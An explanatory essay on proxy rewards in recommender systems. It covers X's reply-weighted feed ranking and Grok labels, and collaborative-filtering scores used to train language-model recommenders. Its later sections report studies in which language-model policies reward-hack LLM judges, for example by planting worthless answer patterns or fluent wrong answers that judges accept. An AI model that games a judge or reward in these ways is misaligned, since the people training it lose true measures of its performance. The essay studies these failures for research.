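A like usually signals approval, but a reply may be thanks, advice, a joke or an insult, and P(reply) does not distinguish between them. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, recorded their feeds through a browser extension, and gave them a questionnaire on 19 personal values, such as tolerance and dominance.

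404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from accounts participants had chosen to follow reflected their stated values, while the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to run against those values. Participants mostly liked and reposted material they agreed with, but their replies often went to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the researchers found signs that the algorithm learned disproportionately from them. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and the researchers could not determine why.

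The study was observational, so it can't isolate the effect of the reply weight from other causes, such as a larger supply of posts that Democrats dislike. A user also doesn't necessarily regret seeing a post that clashes with their values. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably want to see views other than their own, and that a feed matched to their values could become an echo chamber. The study does support the narrower criticism that X's ranking favoured posts that drew replies, whether those replies showed interest or hostility.

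Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted much of this in a post on 18 August 2026. Bier called the finding out of date but wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction). X had known that when people replied angrily, the feed showed them more such posts. In July, according to Bier, X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier did not say how X defined or counted ragebait, so the size of the fall is hard to assess.

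The August code contains a change of this type, but its arithmetic differs from Bier's description. For original posts between people who follow each other, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20, or four times the usual weight. Either Bier described an addition as a multiplication, or X changed the setting before the release.

With the invented numbers, suppose a friend's holiday photo competes with a stranger's provocative post, which scores 0.45 after the discount. To rank higher, the photo needs a reply chance of about 7.5% at the ordinary weight, but only 1.9% with the boost. The boost doesn't change the provocative post's own score. It pushes that post down only when a friend has posted something the viewer might answer, so a person with few mutual followers gets little protection.

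### Facebook's points, and how authors responded

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversation between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published the point values behind this change, from leaked internal documents. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction such as a heart or an angry face, or a reshare without comment, was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total according to how close the two people interacting were.

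The designers intended long comments to be a sign of worthwhile conversation. Facebook's researchers found that they were often a sign of a quarrel, and that publishers and political parties had noticed this. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and said the algorithm was the reason. Long comments therefore indicated worthwhile conversation only in past data, if at all.

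Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that the formula caused polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the more modest finding that the formula changed what parties chose to post.

The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction in stages, from five times that of a like in 2017 to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, with no drop in activity. Weighting angry reactions had apparently done harm without increasing engagement. In January 2021, an engineering account of the News Feed still described models for "meaningful interactions", which use a single network to predict several outcomes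 (Facebook, 2021).

Authors on X can learn the ranking weights without leaked documents, because X publishes them. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use published weights to game the feed. Within a week of the August 2026 release, Hutchinson published an article presenting the weights as guidance on what to post. Some authors also have money at stake, since X shares revenue with them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X began using Grok in July to remove accounts from the revenue scheme for soliciting engagement.

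Keeping the weights secret wouldn't solve the problem. The Polish party worked out Facebook's formula, or enough of it, from the reach of its own posts. Secrecy slows authors down, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that a weight is wrong.

### Labels that nobody outside X can define

Using Grok to judge posts moves part of the reward out of the formula and into a language model. Bekavac and Mayer's audit of the older repository shows how much of the reward outsiders can then no longer see. The repository has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full, so they worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished feed, tracing each decision to the data, model or setting behind it. At every step they checked that the live product could reach that code. Each trail ended either inside the repository or at something X had not released, which they call a dead-end.

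They also sorted components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

- **Fully inspectable:** the code contains both the logic and its settings, as with the rule that drops posts older than 48 hours.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is public, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- **Interface only:** the code calls an outside service and uses the answer, with no sign of how the service reached it.
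- **Opaque:** the code contains a name and nothing more.

When a paying subscriber's reply is considered for the feed of someone who doesn't follow them, the code first checks the post against an age limit, which anyone can inspect. An external model called Navi then predicts 15 actions. (The May 2026 notes also list 15, but for Phoenix, in the other repository.) The code multiplies the predictions by weights and adds them up. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the score. The auditors could see every operation except the most important ones, because the code omits Navi and gives all 30 ranking weights a default of 0.0, a placeholder under which every post would score zero.

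The permitted range for the weight on a report is −20,000 to 0, so a predicted report can never help a post. For 22 of the other weights, the permitted range is −10,000 to 10,000, which doesn't show whether the action counts for or against a post.

The audit found 13 dead-ends in all, including the ranking models, the production values of the weights, the switches that turn components on, and the source of a list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into people's feeds. Several dead-ends concern Grok. When its layer is on, the code attaches 13 annotations to each post, including labels for gore, adult content, violence, spam and low quality, and a score for "slop", a slang term for mass-produced content, often made with AI. The annotations can feed the ranking model's inputs, four filters that remove posts, and a factor that rescales the post's ranking score.

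The code does not define "spam", "slop" or "low quality". It acts on labels from Grok, and X has not published the prompt, the model or the criteria. The auditors therefore could not tell how posts get these labels or how many legitimate posts the filters remove. The prompt alone would not fully answer these questions, since Grok might label the same post differently on a second run. X stores one label per post and reuses it, so a label that was wrong by chance would stay with the post.

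One annotation records whether a post is left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for metrics, and the auditors found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They could not establish whether systems outside the release use the annotation.

The repository still contains 2023 files that refer to 36 settings nobody has defined since, including the 17 engagement weights of the old ranker. Without the check for reachable code, Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these settings as hidden parts of the live system. Anyone who quotes the 2023 weights risks the same mistake. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website built around them, gives values of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. These match the much-repeated claim that the two kinds of reply are worth 27 and 150 likes, but both ratios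 belong to a ranker that the 2025 product no longer uses.

Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that an audit of released code can't show which branches run in production or how often a filter is triggered. They did not examine the newer repository. Its August release includes the weights, one of the things they found missing, so an outsider can now calculate how much a predicted reply adds to a post's score. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, quotes X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, on the aim of letting outsiders examine and criticise the ranking. But *What's missing* lists several parts that X still withholds, including Phoenix's trained parameters, several severity thresholds and the prompts of Grox, the service that classifies posts in the new system. Outsiders therefore still can't find out exactly what makes a post spam.

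### When a label cancels the reply points

In November 2026 X reportedly introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Grok's spam check assigns them, whatever the size of the account. Under X's description of the reply label, the home ranking leaves predicted replies out of the score of any post that carries it. The other labels do the same for shares and clicks. In symbols, the reply term becomes

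(1 − b) × weight_reply × P(reply)

where b is 1 if the post has the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Nobody outside X has confirmed that this is live. The feed reportedly looks up the labels for the top 200 candidates each time it assembles a page, which suggests that X plans to use them. But the public code does not include the last switch, which would apply the labels in the ranking.

P(reply) was supposed to pick out posts that start conversations, but users found that they could raise it effortlessly by adding "Agree or disagree?" A language model can read the post and, in principle, tell bait from a real question, so the label adds a missing feature to the reward.

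It also adds the judge's mistakes, and a single mistake can remove almost all of a post's score. If Grok wrongly labels the useful question, which does ask for replies, the question's score falls from 0.60 to 0.002, far below the holiday photo's. If a friend posted the question, the boosted reply weight raises its initial score to 2.40, but the label still reduces it to 0.002. An appeal for a lost dog, a request for a plumber's number and a researcher's call for volunteers all ask for replies or shares too. Whether Grok labels them depends on a definition that X hasn't published.

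Meanwhile, the provocation may not get the label, because it draws replies without asking for them. If Grok labels only the question, the question's score falls from 0.60 to 0.002 while the provocation's stays at 0.60, so two posts that used to tie are now in the wrong order. The label detects solicitation, but the harm in the four-post example came from regret. The two overlap, but many posts have one without the other.

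Authors will adapt to the label as they did to the weight. Once "Reply with your answer" lowers a post's score, they have reason to look for wordings that draw as many replies without being labelled, and to copy the ones that work. The posts most likely to spread would then be bait that Grok fails to label, and its error rate on bait from November 2026 would be a poor guide to its error rate the following spring.

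A gentler design would reduce the damage from a single mistake. If Grok gave a probability that a post is bait, the formula could remove that fraction of the reply points. A question with a 30% chance of being bait would then keep 0.42 of its 0.60. X already allows for error in its visibility rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that these rules apply 26 fewer checks to a post when the viewer follows the author, and attributes this to the greater harm of wrongly hiding such a post than a stranger's.

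Neither measure would show how often the label is wrong. For that, X would have to draw a random sample of labelled and unlabelled posts, have people judge them against a written definition, and publish the error rates separately for different languages and kinds of post. It would also have to repeat this as authors changed their wording.

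## What goes wrong when one recommender's scores train another?

X's ranking formula combines predictions using weights that people chose. Engineers can avoid choosing weights by training one recommender on another's scores. Usually, they train a language model on the scores of a frozen collaborative-filtering model.

Another recommender's scores are useful as rewards because they can distinguish between misses. Suppose a runner's next logged purchase is a water bottle. A hit-or-miss reward gives running socks and a chainsaw the same 0. A collaborative-filtering model can score the socks higher because other runners bought them, even if this runner never saw them. Pan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlexRec* that most pairs of users and items never appear in the logs, so engineers commonly train a model to fill in the missing rewards. That model's errors then enter training, and a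 large enough error turns a negative advantage into a positive one.

### Higher rewards, worse predictions

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four rewards on two Amazon datasets. The simplest was the hit-or-miss reward. Another added a penalty for misses, which was largest for the wrong items that the policy had rated most likely. The semantic reward measured how similar the generated item's text was to the text of the item the person chose next. The collaborative reward was the score from SASRec, a widely used model that predicts a person's next item from the sequence of earlier ones.

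| Reward | HR@10, industrial supplies | HR@10, toys |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss, with ranking penalty | 0.1707 | 0.1125 |
| Hit or miss | 0.1705 | 0.1086 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.0587 | 0.0556 |
| Collaborative-filtering score | 0.0889 | 0.0437 |

The semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising in training while accuracy fell. SASRec's limits can't explain the whole drop. Its HR@10 was 0.1088 on industrial supplies and 0.0581 on toys, so a policy that copied its rankings would have done better than the one trained on its scores.

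The semantic reward fails because a vague guess can earn a higher average reward than a specific one when it is uncertain which item is correct. This can happen even though the correct item always earns the most. Suppose a person is equally likely to buy any of four office products next. Recommending one of them earns 1 if it is right and, say, 0.2 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.4. Recommending an assorted office pack with a similarity of 0.6 to all four earns 0.6 every time, although the person never buys it.

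Kong and colleagues saw a similar failure in MiniOneRec when they kept the hit-or-miss reward but replaced the ranking penalty with SASRec's scores. Accuracy dropped markedly while the reward kept climbing, and they suggested reward hacking as the cause. The relative size of the two terms may have contributed. In the beauty-product data that Li and colleagues used, a typical item's SASRec score varies between users with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the scores in MiniOneRec vary as much, a wrong item can easily earn more than the right one, even though the right one gets a bonus of 1.

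These two results are not fully independent, because the papers share several authors. The training in Tan and colleagues' comparison also did little to restrain the policy. The figures in the top row match those of a version trained without supervised fine-tuning, so the other runs probably skipped it too. The reference model for the KL penalty changed along with the policy, which weakens the penalty. A recommender that starts from a well-tuned model and stays closer to it during training might lose much less accuracy.

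### Fewer items for the same number of people

Li and colleagues trained more gently and found damage that measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed. They started from a fine-tuned language model with half a billion parameters and used SASRec's raw score as the reward. They used data on 15,750 test users and 7,819 items from Amazon Beauty, and 19,679 users and 10,052 items from Amazon Sports and Outdoors.

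A language model has to name items in tokens, and the experiments used two kinds of ID. A Semantic ID is a short sequence of codes derived from the item's description, so similar items share codes. An Atomic ID is a single token reserved for one item. In both cases the software blocks any output that isn't in the catalogue.

To measure item exposure, they counted how many different items ranked first for at least one test user. The table gives this count and HR@10 before and after training on SASRec's scores, averaged over three runs.

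| Data and identifiers | Distinct first items, before | After | HR@10, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, Semantic IDs | 1,317 | 837 | 0.0851 | 0.0843 |
| Sports, Semantic IDs | 840 | 169 | 0.0473 | 0.0418 |
| Beauty, Atomic IDs | 857 | 544 | 0.0899 | 0.0888 |
| Sports, Atomic IDs | 463 | 168 | 0.0487 | 0.0496 |

On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the fall in HR@10 could be due to chance, but more than a third of the first-place items disappeared. On Sports with Semantic IDs, each first-place item was ranked first for about 23 people on average before training and 116 afterwards. HR@10 alone would have revealed a problem in only one of the four settings.

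The average also masks a large loss for one group of users. Li and colleagues separately examined users whose hidden item was moderately popular, about two in five test users. On Beauty with Atomic IDs, HR@10 fell by 1% overall but by 28% in this group. More hits among the other users offset most of the group's loss.

Reinforcement learning itself did not cause the drop in the number of distinct first items. When the researchers replaced SASRec's scores with random numbers, the count stayed within 21 of its starting value in every setting. With the hit-or-miss reward plus a ranking penalty, it rose on Beauty and fell by no more than 13% on Sports.

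### An item's average score and its fit to one person

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

r(u,i) = m(i) + ε(u,i)

Here u is a user's history and i is an item. The item mean, m(i), is the item's average score over many users, estimated from 4,000 histories. The residual, ε(u,i), is the item's score for this user minus that average. An item with a high m scores well with nearly everyone, while a high ε means the item is an unusually good match for this user.

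They then trained a separate policy on each part. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, training on m alone left 32 distinct first items, and HR@10 fell to 0.0318. Training on ε alone left 1,830, more than before reinforcement learning began. On Sports, the counts were 15 for m and 699 for ε.

Varying the amount of the item mean, m, in the reward gave further strong evidence that it causes much of the narrowing. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, doubling m left 358 distinct items, the ordinary score left 837, halving m left 1,349, and removing it left 1,830. The count rose at every step in all four settings. The item mean isn't the only cause, because in three of the four settings the count after training on ε alone was still below its starting value.

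Popularity, measured as the logarithm of the number of past interactions, accounts for only part of the variation in the item mean m (38% on Beauty and 67% on Sports). This may explain why subtracting a penalty for popular items helped less than subtracting m. With Semantic IDs, the stronger of two popularity penalties left 1,377 distinct items on Beauty and 349 on Sports.

### Why the scorer's rankings are more varied than the policy's

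When SASRec ranks the catalogue itself, it puts 3,407 different items in first place across the test users on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. For the same users, the policies trained on its scores with Semantic IDs put only 837 and 169 different items first. SASRec's scores therefore contain a lot of user-specific information that the policies do not learn.

The likely reason is that direct ranking and training use the scores differently. To rank directly, SASRec scores all 7,819 Beauty items for one person and puts the highest first. With so many candidates, a large ε often decides which item comes first. GRPO compares only 16 items generated by the policy, then adjusts parameters shared by all users. An item with a high m tends to outscore the others in its group whoever the user is, so updates from thousands of users all raise its probability. The residual raises the same item's probability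 for some users and lowers it for others, so the policy benefits from it only by learning which histories go with an increase and which with a decrease.

Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but several of their results fit it. GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group, which cancels anything that raises all of one person's scores together but not an advantage that one item has with everybody. Standardising the scores separately for each user has the same limitation, and on Beauty with Semantic IDs it left 699 distinct items, fewer than the ordinary reward did. Making the KL penalty ten times stronger barely changed the count, which was 847. With Atomic IDs on Beauty, raising the learning rate in two steps reduced the count from 776 to 544 and then to 482, so faster learning did not help.

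### Subtracting the mean

The first correction Li and colleagues propose is per-item centring, which uses r(u,i) − m(i) as the reward and requires no change to the scorer. The invented example below gives each score followed by its centred value.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Cara | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 7 → −1 | 8 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 8 |
| Curl cream | 2 → −1 | 6 → 3 | 1 → −2 | 3 |
| Sun cream | 6 → 3 | 1 → −2 | 2 → −1 | 3 |

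By raw score, shampoo comes first for all three people. After centring, Ana gets sun cream, Ben gets curl cream and Cara gets shampoo.

The example also shows how centring can reduce accuracy. Ana's raw score is still higher for shampoo than for sun cream. If SASRec's prediction is correct and she will probably buy shampoo next, centring has replaced a likely hit with a less likely one.

Even after centring, some items' scores vary much more than others'. Suppose one item is 2 points above its mean for a given user, and its scores have a standard deviation of 4. Another is 1 point above its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Centring alone favours the first item, even though 2 points is ordinary variation for it and the second item's score is unusually high. Per-item standardisation divides each centred score by the item's standard deviation, giving 0.5 and 2, so the second item gets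 the higher reward. Setting a minimum for the divisor stops tiny deviations from becoming huge rewards when an item's scores hardly vary.

The next table gives the number of distinct first items, with HR@10 in brackets.

| Data and identifiers | Ordinary score | Centred | Standardised | Hit or miss, with ranking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, Semantic IDs | 837 (0.0843) | 1,830 (0.0813) | 1,915 (0.0818) | 1,659 (0.0876) |
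| Sports, Semantic IDs | 169 (0.0418) | 699 (0.0433) | 1,652 (0.0464) | 788 (0.0495) |
| Beauty, Atomic IDs | 544 (0.0888) | 829 (0.0904) | 874 (0.0903) | 953 (0.0925) |
| Sports, Atomic IDs | 168 (0.0496) | 266 (0.0506) | 366 (0.0513) | 406 (0.0501) |

The largest gain is on Sports with Semantic IDs, where standardisation gives 9.8 times as many distinct items as the ordinary score. In the other settings it gives between 1.6 and 2.3 times as many.

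Compared with the ordinary score, both corrections raised average accuracy in every setting except Beauty with Semantic IDs. There, centring lowered HR@10 by 0.003, a statistically significant loss of about 47 hits among 15,750 users. Standardisation lowered it by 0.0025, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance. For users whose hidden item was moderately popular, accuracy rose in all four settings, and standardisation multiplied their HR@10 by 1.3 to 2.8. On Beauty, accuracy fell somewhat for users whose hidden item was among the most popular.

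The hit-or-miss reward with a ranking penalty, shown in the last column, was more accurate than either corrected score in three of the four settings. It also led to more distinct items than standardisation in both Atomic ID settings. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because this reward used a higher learning rate with Semantic IDs. The corrections fix a fault in the collaborative reward, but it is harder to recommend when the results don't show that it beats the simpler hit-or-miss reward.

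Li and colleagues found the same narrowing when they repeated the experiment with three other collaborative-filtering models. The ordinary score reduced the number of distinct items in all 16 combinations of model, data and identifier, and both corrections raised it again. Raising variety can lower accuracy, however. With a two-tower model as the scorer, on Sports with Semantic IDs, standardisation raised the count from 412 to 3,079 but cut HR@10 from 0.0475 to 0.0392. The narrowing also appeared in two other language models, even as their accuracy rose. All the language models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and all the data came from Amazon.

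A few items cause much of the loss of variety. Correcting only the 1% of items with the highest mean scores, 79 items on Beauty, recovered between 27% and 44% of the variety that full centring restored. Correcting the top 10% recovered between 63% and 77%. A team worried about accuracy could therefore start by correcting a small part of the catalogue.

### Ranking models that score unfamiliar lists

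Large shops usually already have a production ranking model, which is a convenient source of rewards. Its training data come from items that earlier systems displayed. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, a 2026 paper on training with such rewards, warns that any bias in the ranking model can limit the gains and may lead to reward hacking. The problem could also worsen over time. If a policy stops showing an item and the next ranking model is trained on that policy's logs, the new model has even less evidence about the item.

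Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger at the Chinese retailer JD.com in *OxygenREC-v2*. They say that a ranking model trained on logs is unreliable on outputs unlike those it learned from, so a policy can raise that model's score without making better recommendations. Their evidence is thin. Training on the ranking model's score raised HR@1 from 4.62% to 5.54% but lowered HR@512 from 43.24% to 43.09%. They take the drop as a sign that the reward reordered good candidates without finding new ones. But the drop is tiny, and the comparison does not track the ranking model's score, so it can't show that score rising while quality fell.

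OxygenREC-v2 does not use the ranking model. It rewards the policy for matching the codes of items that people later chose. The policy also learns from a copy of itself that can see some of the person's later clicks and purchases during training. HR@512 reached 44.14%, but a change to the earlier training stage had alone raised it to 43.82%, so most of the improvement came from that change rather than the new reward.

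Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a second team at JD.com, tested a production ranking model more directly in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. They had a policy generate 50 candidates for each user, noted the position of the item the user chose, and then reordered the candidates by the ranking model's score. The chosen item's average position barely improved, from 15.8 to 15.3. With 128 candidates it got slightly worse, from 35.6 to 35.9, perhaps because a longer list contains more items for which the ranking model had little training data.

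These averages combine large gains in some cases with large losses in others. In the 42% of cases where the policy had placed the chosen item outside the top third of the 50 items, the ranking model moved it up from about 30th to 19th. From these figures, we can infer that it moved the item down from about 5th to 13th in the other 58%.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers selected the cases. If a policy has ranked an item badly, almost any other ordering will look better. Even a random shuffle would move an item from 30th to about 25th. The ranking model did better than a shuffle, so its scores contained useful information. But a policy that gives those scores equal weight in every case will unlearn some of what it already does well.

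Xu and colleagues therefore apply the reward only when the policy has ranked the chosen item poorly and the ranking model places that item near the top, well above unrelated items. In all other cases, the policy learns only from the logged choice. HR@10 rose from 11.0% to a peak of 12.2% during training and ended at 11.6%. In a live test, views of product pages rose by 0.43%.

*FlexRec* instead gives less weight to rewards when its scoring model's uncertainty is high. This should help with scores that are noisy for lack of data. It may do little about the item mean, because a model can have low uncertainty when it gives a bestseller high scores for all users.

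### Accuracy is also a proxy

All the offline accuracy figures here count only logged choices as correct, so they too are proxies for the intended objective. Tan and colleagues describe the rising collaborative reward as out of line with "the true objective", but their experiment shows only that it was out of line with logged choices.

The hit-or-miss reward also has a built-in advantage in these comparisons because it trains the recommender to do exactly what HR@10 measures. Its lead over the collaborative reward could shrink or even reverse if people rated the recommendations instead.

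Measuring the loss of item exposure doesn't require treating logged choices as correct answers, since it only involves counting distinct items. But the count doesn't show whether people were worse off. Showing 169 sports products to nearly 20,000 people may serve them poorly, or most of them may have wanted one of the 169. Finding out would require asking them, or at least observing whether they return.

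## Which mistakes of a language model judge does training exploit?

A collaborative-filtering model learns its scores from past purchases. A language model judge doesn't need purchase data, because developers can describe what they want in words and have the judge score each output against the description. Judges make many kinds of mistakes, and training exploits some far more than others.

### Quality, bias and noise

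Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

J = q + B + ε

where q is the true quality of the output. B is the judge's bias, the part of its error that depends on features of the output, such as length or a confident tone. The noise, ε, varies at random from one scoring to the next. In this model, reward hacking means that training raises the average B while the average q stays level or falls.

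Suppose a recommender writes a short reason for each film it suggests. The judge adds 0.2 to the score when the reason sounds confident, and its noise typically moves a score by 0.3 in either direction. On a single output, the noise matters more than the bias. Over 10,000 outputs, the noise averages out to about 0.003 for confident and hesitant reasons alike, so the policy learns nothing from it, while the bias stays at 0.2 and rewards the policy for sounding confident.

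Better film choices also raise the average score, but to make them the policy must learn what each viewer likes. Confident wording raises the score for every viewer, so it has the same advantage in training as an item with a high mean score under a collaborative-filtering reward.

Some biases are harmless, because GRPO cancels any amount that the judge adds equally to every output for a prompt. But noise can become bias if a service stores one verdict per item, as X does with Grok's labels. A policy can then learn which items the judge overrated by chance.

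### Why most of the evidence comes from mathematics

To see whether training raises q or B, researchers need to measure q separately from the judge's score. Most controlled experiments therefore use mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

Training should exploit a judge's mistakes in recommendation too, since any policy trained on a judge's verdicts will produce more of what the judge accepts. The error rates will differ, however, and some errors won't occur. For example, a recommender that must choose from a catalogue can't answer with a stray punctuation mark. It can exploit the judge only by recommending items the judge overrates or through any text it writes itself. On a social feed, the people who write posts can also exploit the judge.

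Grading mathematics is also easier for a language model judge than grading recommendations. Many mathematics judges are given the correct answer and only have to compare the response with it, whereas a recommendation judge has to account for the individual user's taste.

### Loophole exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether it is possible to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They collected 14 patterns of worthless answer from earlier research, ranging from a lone symbol to a bare assertion that the answer is correct. For each of seven judges, they measured the false-positive rate of each pattern, meaning the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted it. They also sampled the policy before training to find out how often it produced each pattern. Multiplying the two gives the loophole exposure:

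loophole exposure = frequency of the pattern × false-positive rate

Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. In an invented example, one pattern appears in 2% of the policy's outputs and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another appears in 1% of outputs and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 outputs per training step, as in the study, the first pattern would earn about 3.1 rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.60) and the second about 2.3. The first pattern therefore grows faster, even though the judge rejects it more often.

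The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 sampled answers). Lyu and colleagues therefore planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and rotated these percentages among the patterns so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on its false-positive rate. They then trained the policy with GRPO in 36 main runs, three of them without planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

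This happened in 12 runs.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|
| Loophole exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, training first exploited a pattern that had neither the highest frequency nor the highest false-positive rate. Six more runs had only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the other two measures gave different predictions of which would be exploited first. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six of these runs.

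The likely reason is that a pattern must collect several hundred rewards before training exploits it. In the main runs, exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began, and a pattern with twice the exposure (rewards per step) took about half as many steps. Training did not exploit any pattern in those runs with an exposure below 1.92.

Exposure predicts only which pattern training exploits first. In six runs, a second pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, its acceptance rate largely determines the group's average score, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still score above that average. In the invented example, the 90% pattern could eventually overtake the 60% one if the policy still sometimes produced it.

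The study used one small policy and 14 patterns that were already known. Larger policies may exploit others. Because the patterns were planted, the results show which available loophole comes to dominate, but give little evidence about how such patterns first appear.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, no pattern took off, even at an exposure of 9.4.

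GRPO explains much of this. With groups of eight and a reward of 1 or 0, the advantage of an accepted output is

A = √(7(1 − s) / 8s)

where s is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts one output in eight, that output's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts five, each gets about 0.7. An accepted exploit on a hard problem is often one of very few rewarded outputs, so it has a large effect on the policy. In the experiment, its advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

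For training to exploit a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all outputs on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. A worthless pattern with a 60% acceptance rate is therefore well above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where training would make it rarer. One pattern with a false-positive rate of 30% did not become more common even on hard problems, because the judge accepted 26% of the policy's other answers. A score that takes this into account predicted which patterns would be exploited at all somewhat better than plain exposure did.

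The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. For a recommender, the equivalent of a hard problem might be a new customer for whom the judge rejects most suggestions. If the same reasoning applies, exploitation would start with the customers the recommender has the least data on, but these experiments did not test that.

### Why training exploited the more accurate judge more often

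One judge in the study was a general reasoning model, and another was a version of it that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally. Yet training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one.

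The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the worthless patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original judge. The accuracy test did not reveal this because ordinary answers almost never contain such patterns. Until training makes these patterns common, a judge can misjudge all of them and lose almost no average accuracy.

Larger judges were not always safer either. The largest judge that Lyu and colleagues trained against, with 35 billion parameters, rejected almost every pattern but accepted one on 85% of problems. A judge with half a billion parameters, built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

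### Wrong answers that look right

Policies can also exploit a judge's ordinary-looking mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, with no planted patterns and with judges that did not see the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters, over 150 training steps.

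| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| OLMo 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

Depth is the share of the possible rise in the judge's false-positive rate that had occurred by the later part of training. At a depth of 0, the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and at 1 it accepts every wrong answer.

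The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. For example, the Qwen 7B judge accepted an answer in which the policy correctly calculated the number of drawings for each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The average gain in accuracy was at most four percentage points in each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with the judge's reward was due to the judge. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when correct answers were rewarded directly, so its failure to improve may reflect the short training. The short training does not explain why its accuracy fell to 9% and 2%, however, because accuracy stayed at about 32% with the correct reward.

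A team could easily have misread the training logs. Training the larger policy with the Qwen 3B judge raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of the policy's single most likely answers barely changed. The policy had become more consistent in giving the answers that were already most likely, which raised the sampled accuracy without making it much better at mathematics.

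Wang also compared two explanations for how quickly and deeply a policy exploits a judge: the capability gap between them and the quality of the judge. Exploitation came 3.5 times sooner and went deeper with a 0.5B policy and a 3B judge than with a 1.5B policy and a 7B judge. The first pair has the wider gap, so a wider gap did not protect the judge in this comparison. Exploitation was also shallower for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between this ability and depth.

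This favours judge quality as the explanation, but 12 combinations are too few to rule out the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and the two were about equally good at the problems, so the experiment barely tests a weak judge supervising a strong policy. The results for the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters show that size alone is a poor guide across model families.

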